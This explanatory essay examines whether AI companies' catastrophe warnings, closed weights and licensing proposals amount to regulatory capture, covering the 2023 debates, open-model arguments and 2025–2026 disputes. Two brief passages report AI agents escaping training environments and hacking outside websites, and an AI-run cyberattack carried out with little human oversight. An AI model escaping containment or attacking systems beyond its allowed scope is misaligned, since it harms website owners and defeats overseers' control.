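# The charge that safety-justified secrecy serves incumbent AI companies

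## Closed models, extinction warnings and calls for licensing in 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released its best model yet without explaining how it had built it. In May its chief executive asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. That month he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two other leading AI companies, also signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Several prominent machine-learning researchers, along with open-source developers and investors, said that talk of catastrophe gave the companies a respectable reason to keep secrets and to ask for rules that smaller competitors could not meet. Critics of corporate power made a related complaint. The companies rejected the accusation, as did many people outside them who fear the same dangers. The dispute resumed in 2025 and 2026, when much more evidence was available.

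### Weights, and what else a company can keep secret

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well. President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines a weight as a "numerical parameter" that helps determine the model's outputs. Anyone with a full set of weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change it through further training, without asking its maker.

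The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model's weights are private, and people can use it only through its maker's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model, as seen from outside, as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, with filters before and after them, but users cannot tell. With an open-weight model, users can compute the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text.

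*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the division of models into open and closed "reductive, but useful". The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and paid APIs, to the release of weights, code and training data together. People commonly call the first four levels closed, so a closed model may still have an enormous number of users. They also commonly call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licences and without their training code.

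A company that keeps a model's weights private can cut off a user who is trying to do harm, and it can fix a fault for everybody at once. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and people can remove the model's safeguards far more easily. Whether this justifies closing a particular model depends on how dangerous the model is and how much its release would add to the danger that other models and technologies already pose.

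The same control also benefits the company commercially, because customers have to pay it for access. A lasting advantage like this is called a moat, a term that Fortune (2023) credits to the investor Warren Buffett. The strength of the moat that closed weights provide depends on how soon someone else can train a comparable model and give it away. At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

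A company can withhold a model's weights, its methods, and its findings about what the model can do, including anything dangerous. The methods include the training data, the model's design (its architecture) and the way it was trained. Companies disclose different combinations of these. OpenAI released neither the weights nor the methods with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing both competition and safety, but it includes exam results and a long account of risks, among them cyberattacks and disinformation. Many open-weight developers publish the weights but say little about the data.

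An argument for one kind of secrecy does not automatically justify another. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has doesn't let anyone run it or remove its safeguards. A safety case for hiding that number has to rest on another concern, such as the worry that publishing it would help rivals build equally dangerous models sooner. But a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would hide the number too. Secrecy about test results raises a different problem, because it prevents outsiders from checking whether the danger is as large as the company claims.

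### Two meanings of regulatory capture

The accusation about rules borrows from economics. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea.

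Stigler asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the government when it could seek money. He reasoned that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it, while a limit on entry avoids this problem. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter it, and offered American examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

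The trucking case also bears on AI because public reasons and private interests shaped the same rule, so finding one at work does not rule out the other. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. There was a sound public reason for this, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railways were losing business to trucks and had a private reason to want the limits too. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared limits on four-wheel trucks across 48 states and found them looser where the roads were better, where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from trucks.

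*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more widely, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad policy that no company pushed for is not capture, and neither is a good policy that companies wanted. This definition covers Stigler's barriers to entry, as well as rules that are too weak or missing because companies lobbied against them.

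Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI use "capture" in Stigler's sense. In a majority of their 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, experts feared instead that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. The group was small, and Wei and colleagues chose it partly for convenience, though they contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

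The choice of definition changes what counts as evidence. If a company publicly asks for licensing and then works to weaken a bill, Stigler's definition counts the second act in the company's favour, since a firm that wanted high barriers would be unlikely to lower them. Under the wider definition, weakening the bill may still be capture, but of the opposite kind.

The phrase "against the public interest" is also hard to apply. A licensing rule that shuts out small developers harms the public if the catastrophic risks are imaginary, but it may benefit the public on balance if the risks are real and the rule reduces them. Deciding whether such a rule would be capture therefore requires some view of the danger, which is what the two sides disagree about.

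### The events of 2023

On 24 February, Meta launched a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported, and copies spread by torrent, which needs no central server. By 12 March, a programmer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The leak was an early sign that a company can do little once its weights are out.

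OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its technical details. That month, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. Few signatures came from the leading AI companies.

In early April a Google engineer, whom Fortune later named as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a defensible advantage over open-source AI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) made it public on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and not the company's.

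Twelve days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate committee and proposed that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Under such licensing, a developer would need official permission before training or releasing a model. Licensing is also Stigler's favourite example of a barrier to entry. The timing made the proposal look more self-interested, because the public had just read that OpenAI and the other big companies had no moat.

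The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its extinction statement on 30 May. The single 22-word sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio are two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed either.

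The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* offer evidence for both sides. The heads of three companies with closed models signed, and the leaders of the company that had shared its weights with researchers did not, which is roughly what one would expect if commercial interest decided who worries about extinction. But many academics with no AI company to protect also signed, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. So did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers, and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which had made its name by giving away an image model.

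The sentence also called for very little, and it did not mention licences or closed models. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was kept short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. Evidence connecting the warning with a barrier to entry would have to come from what the companies asked for elsewhere.

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that applied until officials set another. Developers had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests, but they did not need a licence. The order also told agencies to promote competition and to watch for dominant firms using their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors.

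Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of AI*, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration with the European Union. It quoted the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Near the end of the summit, most of the big American AI companies, this time including Meta, signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release.

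The technology newsletter Platformer had just described the industry as regulated gently and on its own terms. In *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the summit, its writer reported hearing from many people in the industry and in universities who disagreed. They called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary, and some argued that such government rules would benefit only the biggest companies.

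### The charge and the facts it depends on

The charge is that warnings of catastrophe from AI, and the secrecy those warnings justify, serve the commercial interests of the companies that already lead the market. In its harshest form, executives exaggerate a danger they do not believe in, while in its mildest they sincerely believe their warnings, which also help their business. Only the harshest form requires anyone to be lying, and the danger could be real even if they were.

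How much of the charge stands up depends on four questions of fact:

1. Why did the companies keep their weights, methods and findings to themselves?
2. What did they ask lawmakers for, in public and in private?
3. Would the rules under discussion have kept smaller companies and open-weight developers out of the market?
4. How far do the safety advocates who repeat the warnings depend on the companies for money, jobs or access?

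## The charge made by open-source researchers and investors

On 29 October 2023, the day before Biden signed his executive order, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In posts that DailyAI collected, LeCun also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He wrote that if those people succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, and that this would be a catastrophe.

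Andrew Ng made a similar accusation the same week in the Australian Financial Review. Ng is a Stanford professor who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and once taught Altman. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he considered the fear of extinction and the call for burdensome licensing two bad ideas that combined into a "massively, colossally dumb" one. He also said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

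Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a milder document, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its 1,821 signatories included LeCun and Ng. They called the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of AI models could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong rules could concentrate power. They conceded that open models carry risks and did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

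### The argument in five premises

Two long essays from the summer of 2023, by the investor Marc Andreessen and the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard, supply most of the reasoning behind these short statements. None of the accusers sets the whole argument out in order, and some of them reject parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Open-weight models threaten the profits of the incumbents, the companies already leading the market. (A factual claim.)
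2. Fear of extinction makes restrictions on open models politically acceptable. (A factual claim.)
3. The incumbents spread that fear or exploit it. (A factual claim.)
4. The restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. (A forecast, which facts can support or undermine.)
5. Control by a few companies is more dangerous than open models are. (Mainly a value judgement.)

Premise 5 depends partly on facts, because anyone weighing the two dangers has to estimate how likely each is. But two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much freedom and competition to give up for a small reduction in the chance of disaster.

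### How much open models threatened the incumbents

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is a memo that Luke Sernau circulated inside Google. Sernau argued that open-source developers were solving in weeks, on tiny budgets, problems that Google was still struggling with. After LLaMA leaked, they had adapted it using low-rank adaptation. In this technique, the developer keeps a large table of weights fixed and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

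Each such correction cost about $100, and people could share and stack them. A group from several universities spent $300 training a model called Vicuna. Researchers at Berkeley then asked people to compare ChatGPT with Koala, a model that cost $100 to train. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

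So at least one engineer at an incumbent thought that free models would take its customers, though many of his colleagues may not have. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, wrote that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. In an interview with The Verge that July, which techyes reproduces, Hassabis said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

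The examples were also weaker than the prices suggest. Sernau himself called the method used to evaluate Vicuna "suspect". Vicuna's makers had trained it partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Most of the cheap models built on LLaMA, an expensive model that Meta had paid to train, so a hundred dollars covered only the cost of improving it. Howard, who strongly supports open models, wrote four months after the leak that the best of them matched the companies' second-tier products but not GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude.

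Premise 1 can still be true despite all this. A free model that is somewhat worse can still take customers and hold down prices, so the incumbents had a reason to dislike open competition even if Sernau was wrong about who would win.

The memo doesn't support the other premises, though. Sernau did not suggest that Google ask for regulation or warn anyone about extinction. He wanted it to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open-source community, as it had with its Android phone software. He also thought secrecy was hopeless because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking their knowledge with them.

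### Bootleggers and Baptists

Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen's explanation of how fear leads to protection for big companies comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, without needing to coordinate. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they shut down legal competitors.

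In a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen describes the Baptists of AI as people who sincerely believe it could kill everyone. The bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation produced a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters hoped it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

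This is weak evidence. The banks might have grown as much, or more, without the law. Almost any regulation benefits some company, so finding a bootlegger is easy. Convincing evidence would show that the bootleggers changed the rule's terms, or got a rule passed that would otherwise have failed.

Ng (2023) supplied evidence against premise 2 in *Keep Open Source Free!*, apparently without meaning to. After talking to officials at two international meetings in San Francisco, he reported that few senior US officials found extinction a realistic risk, and that the subject tended to produce "eye-rolls". The US officials worried about disinformation. A separate American faction wanted to restrict open source so that the country's adversaries could not use it. Ng thought the European Union took extinction more seriously, which he considered a mistake.

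These are one man's impressions of private conversations. But if he was right, extinction warnings were a poor way to lobby Washington in late 2023, and some of the pressure on open models came from people who did not care about extinction.

Premise 3 contains two claims, one much easier to establish than the other. The heads of the three companies had publicly signed an extinction warning, so they certainly helped to spread the idea. Whether they exploited it depends on what they asked lawmakers for.

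### Why control by a few companies might be worse

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes the most careful case for premises 4 and 5. Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, was responding to a July 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and said a government could enforce them through a supervisory authority or licensing.

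Howard starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. A developer that must guarantee safety therefore has to keep the model itself away from the public and offer only a filtered service. An open-weight model could never meet the standard, even if its maker had trained it the same way on the same data, because anyone could download and retrain it.

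People inside the company would still have the full model. They could do things with it that customers could not, including building the next model faster, so their lead would grow. Anybody else who wanted power would try to get the weights through theft, bribery or a job at the right company, or would spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it took to train a model like GPT-4. He expected many of them to succeed. The law-abiding public would have only the filtered service, and a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology on the planet.

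LeCun dismissed the doomsday scenarios as "preposterous", but Howard's argument does not depend on that. Howard argues that if AI stops improving at some point, licensing would be unnecessary and might bring some regulatory capture, which would be "a shame, but we can live with it". But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, as Altman has predicted, he thinks giving a few companies sole legal access to it could destroy society. This becomes more worrying the more seriously a reader takes the companies' own forecasts, so I think it is a much better argument than the claim that AI is harmless.

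Howard's reasoning also has gaps. If thieves can copy weights as easily as he says, the companies would not keep sole control for long, though the public would still be shut out. His alternative, giving everyone the full model, is safe only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. He expects them to, because most people mean well and many experts working in the open find flaws faster, as they have in computer security. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but Howard admits that if criminals could make a dangerous pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, securing all those printers would be "a big job". He considers it a smaller and less invasive job than policing the world's computers.

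LeCun's reasons for fearing concentration were more political. He warned that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control "people's entire digital diet", with consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement, that the history of technology suggests the greatest risk comes from the people who control it.

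Andreessen does not accept premise 5. He thinks the greatest danger is that China comes to dominate AI. According to the extracts in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*, he wanted the big American companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", as long as the government did not protect them from competitors. He expected competition to spread the benefits to everybody. Howard expected the big companies to pull ahead even without new rules, because they have the most data and can use their best models to improve the next ones.

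If Howard is right, defeating a licensing bill would not keep the market open. Later training costs support his view. Konwinski (2026) wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay that LeCun endorsed, that the all-in cost of training a new leading model now reaches into the billions of dollars. Universities can barely take part. The price of computing power has caused that much concentration without a licensing board.

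LeCun, Ng and Howard largely agreed that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the development of models alone. Ng would regulate, for example, a chat service or a medical device built on a model. LeCun accepted rules for products such as driving assistance, but opposed "arbitrary limits on computation levels" in research. But when a criminal runs a downloaded model, a regulator has no product to inspect. Howard would rely on punishing the criminal and protecting likely targets, such as chemical laboratories.

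Elon Musk, who has long warned about AI, replied to Ng that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". A rule that covered only such clusters would exempt most small developers, so premise 4 depends heavily on where a law sets its threshold.

### Three versions of the accusation, and what would prove them

The accusers disagree about what the people issuing warnings have done wrong. Some suggest they are lying. Business Insider used that word in summarising Ng's interview, though in the quoted remarks Ng said companies were "creating fear". In his November letter he wrote that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were "exaggerating" the risks. LeCun came closer to alleging lying on 31 October, when he posted that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk".

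Proving that an executive lied takes evidence of what the executive believed. Internal messages dismissing the danger would be enough, and testimony from former colleagues might be. A profit motive is not enough, because people also profit from saying true things. Warnings an executive gave before having anything to sell would count against the accusation. So does the example of Hinton, who told Ng in reply that he had left Google to speak freely, although his sincerity proves nothing about Altman's. Executives may also be wrong without lying. Earlier in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun had blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" at companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely.

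LeCun made a milder charge against Hinton and Bengio, telling Hinton that they were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. Both men could be honest and this charge could still be true. Supporting it would take evidence that companies pressed for restrictions on open models and that lobbyists or officials used the scientists' warnings to justify them. Without that evidence, the charge shows only that companies and scientists said similar things. Even with it, Hinton would have a good answer if the danger is real, because his warning would still be true even if a company found it useful.

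Howard's version of the charge does not depend on motives, since a rule that would hand AI to a few companies would do so even if its supporters were sincere. He saw no contradiction in executives who warn about AI while building it, because they had explained that they needed the best models to study the risks. Andreessen also wrote that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

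Evidence on this charge has to come from the rules themselves: whom they cover, what compliance costs a newcomer, and how many developers would give up. This is easier to find than evidence about private beliefs because bills are public. But a rule that favours incumbents may still be good if it reduces a real danger.

### What the accusers stood to gain

The accusers had commercial interests too. Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were improving its architecture for free and Meta could use their work in its products. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Android on phones, and to earn money from additional services. Restrictions on open weights would have damaged such a plan.

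Andreessen ended his essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" AI builders. Ng signed the Mozilla statement as a representative of AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz also signed it, as did three people from Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models. One of them, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus wrote that O had "arguably" completely reversed his position on regulation since then. LeCun defended O against his critics.

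Yandle's theory therefore fits the campaign against regulation about as well as the campaign for it. Researchers who believe in open science are the Baptists, and companies and investors that would profit from light rules are the bootleggers.

The Decoder defended LeCun on the grounds that he was eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started Meta's open-model strategy himself, in which case his belief in open models came before his vested interest in them. That defence is reasonable, but it also applies to an executive who worried about AI before founding a company.

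The accusers also have allies with no models to sell. The Mozilla signatories included Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa. Their backing supports premises 4 and 5 but gives little support to premise 3, since the statement they signed does not include the claim that anyone spread fear for profit.

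Andreessen's essay contains the most direct reply to the charge. He writes that questioning people's motives "isn't sufficient" and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He was right, though he also described AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers" and their movement as a cult. Anyone who adopts his rule has to drop the versions of the charge that depend on motive and defend Howard's version instead.

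### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" and that this was stifling start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, a White House colleague, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to make law for the whole country. Amodei replied that people were making "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. Nolan (2025) reported the exchange in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

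Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws and had backed SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from the leading AI companies. SB 53 does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because no other major AI company supported it. If the law helped keep out newcomers, OpenAI and Google should have wanted it too.

LeCun returned to the subject in November 2025, when he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta. Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models.

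An accusation about a reported attack is easier to settle than one about extinction, because the attack either happened as Anthropic described or it did not. But Anthropic held much of the evidence. The attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, so the incident is weak evidence that closed models are safer, although Anthropic was able to see the misuse and ban the accounts.

By May 2026 LeCun was executive chairman of AMI Labs, another AI company, and no longer had Meta's strategy to defend. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he advised people to ignore the heads of the leading AI companies because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". This commercial motive differs from regulatory capture, because a company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful, and can profit from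 that even if legislators never act.

By July, regulatory capture was in the news again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as converging on regulation. It pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* records that OpenAI nevertheless later signed an industry letter from that month defending open-weight models.

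## The charge made by critics of corporate power

Some of the people who accuse AI companies of profiting from fear want far more regulation than the companies do. The best known is Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She spent 13 years at Google, helped organise staff protests there, and left in 2019, saying the company had retaliated against her. Google denied it, according to Time's *Meredith Whittaker*. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Sarah Myers West helps to lead the institute.

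When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Whittaker told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. In July, Myers West said that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). They and their allies complain that such talk advertises the companies' products and draws attention away from the harm those products already do.

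### Extinction warnings as advertising

Fritz (2024), in *Intelligence as Concentration of Power*, asked Whittaker about executives who say they are scared of AI. Whittaker called their "ghost stories" "effectively advertisements for a technology that only a handful of companies have", and doubted that any military would turn down a hyper-destructive superintelligence. She would not guess whether Altman sincerely feared such a machine, so her accusation does not depend on anyone lying. She also thought the companies were inconsistent, because they talk up the terrifying future system but, when they meet regulators, discuss today's products separately and warn that rules would stifle innovation.

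AI Now developed the argument in its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). One chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, argues that promises and warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, both portray AI as all-powerful. This portrayal encourages investment and supports the idea of an arms race with China, according to the chapter, which adds that the policy debate has shrunk to whether AI should go faster or slower.

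Later events have weakened part of this charge. AI Now argued that the warnings made a flawed product sound more powerful than it was, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that by September 2026, leading companies' AI agents had got out of their training environments and hacked outside websites. But critics can still object that the warnings serve as advertising, since accurate warnings may also help sell products.

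It is unclear whether warnings of extinction help AI companies win customers or investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation of the boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the fast development that followed made more people worry about extinction. To show that the warnings helped, the critics would need evidence that customers or investors responded to them. AI Now relies more on company rhetoric, such as a line from OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement that human-level AI could do society enormous good or enormous damage.

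### The harms they want to discuss

Whittaker's list starts with surveillance. In her account, the big technology companies grew by collecting data about everybody to sell advertising, and today's AI is a product of the data and computing power they built up. She also cites an estimate that 100 million people have worked on labelling data or otherwise correcting these systems. Many of them read racist and violent text so that the finished product won't repeat it. Microsoft licenses AI to businesses and governments through private contracts, so the public has little idea where it is used, including on workers, students and citizens.

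*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on Whittaker and on Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of profiting from personal data. It goes further than Whittaker did in the interview, calling the extinction thesis "primarily" an ideological distraction from that business and from the concentration of computing power. That claim is much harder to defend, because many people who hold the thesis have no stake in either.

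Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, restated the argument in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told the public that their best models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Both companies were also expected to go public soon. Shoker told ABC News that Silicon Valley was more comfortable with such talk than with discussing data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people". Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

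Some of her examples support her argument better than others. An AI agent that escapes and hacks a website does harm now, but it is also a small version of what the extinction warnings describe, so those warnings may well draw attention to it. Military use and surveillance are stronger examples, because testing a model before release would do little to stop a government from using a perfectly obedient model to pick targets or watch its citizens.

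### What free weights leave closed

LeCun and Howard want open models to keep AI out of the hands of a few companies, but Whittaker and Myers West doubt that open models can do this. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, 2023) examines who owns each of the things needed to build and run a large model.

Even the most open projects depended on large companies. The nonprofit EleutherAI released its GPT-Neo model with weights, training details and a public dataset under a standard open-source licence, making it far easier to study than Meta's Llama models. But EleutherAI relied on computing power from Amazon, which it got through agreements two of its corporate backers made.

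Computing power is the largest obstacle. A developer who downloads free weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computers that answer users' questions. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running ChatGPT for a week cost more than training GPT-4 had. A small company with a popular product will usually rent those computers from a large one. Much of the software that gets the best performance out of AI chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA, is also tied to one manufacturer's chips.

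Data is a smaller obstacle because anyone can download huge collections of web pages, but turning them into good training material takes a lot of work. The makers of BLOOM, an open model, combined 498 datasets and filtered out spam and other low-quality text by hand. Labelling data usually means paying a commercial platform.

Even free programming tools bring some benefit to the companies that created them. Most AI developers use PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, which came from Google. Students learn to work in the company's way, and what they build fits easily into its products. TensorFlow also runs well on Google's own chips, which it rents out. Cloud services give the large companies control over much of the route to customers as well. Widder and colleagues conclude that most adapted versions of big companies' models are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" and no real alternative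 to it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that free weights put a start-up on equal terms with Google, but it doesn't show that free weights leave the leading AI companies unharmed. A hospital that runs a free model on Amazon's servers pays Amazon and pays OpenAI nothing. The two camps are partly concerned with different incumbents. LeCun accused the leading AI developers, while Whittaker mainly targets the few giant companies that own the computers and the data. Her side includes Meta among the companies it accuses, though LeCun's side sees Meta as an ally.

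Widder and colleagues also respond to Howard's hope that many experts working in the open will find flaws faster. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free code that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites. Anybody could have inspected the code, but too few people did, and the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations.

The critics are less convincing about misuse. They accept that people could do harm with open weights, then ask why renting a similar model from Microsoft or Google would be any safer. One answer is that those companies can cut off a user's access.

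Widder and colleagues do not defend closed models, however, and they agree with the open-source camp on one point. In May 2023 OpenAI opposed burdensome licences and audits for models like its own current ones, but supported them for much more capable models. Widder and colleagues say this "wields regulation as a moat". Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, stood to gain either way, because its subsidiary GitHub was lobbying for the European Union to exempt open-source AI from the new AI Act. Widder and colleagues published a version of the paper in Nature in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. In its abstract they warn that powerful actors were using claims about openness to shape policy, some praising it as good for innovation and democracy and others calling it unsafe.

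### Safety research as a reason to delay laws

Google had also asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act. The final Act exempted many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones, as Yew and Judge (2025) note in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They count open releases among several technical practices that companies present as protecting the public and that can also protect companies from the law. They take the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote code to get around copyright. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law or to influence a future one.

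Their most relevant case is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary policy that says, roughly, that the company will add certain safeguards if tests show a model has reached a certain level of danger. Anthropic's policy describes such tests as providing "strong evidence", and OpenAI's calls for "science-backed" ones. But when California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, Amodei wrote that the science of testing was too new, and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature.

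Yew and Judge think these positions reinforce each other. The tests are good enough to make voluntary promises look rigorous but too immature to put into law, so the sensible policy is always more research. That research also gives the promises more authority. Outsiders often can't check the results because the British government's testing institute withholds them, citing security and intellectual property.

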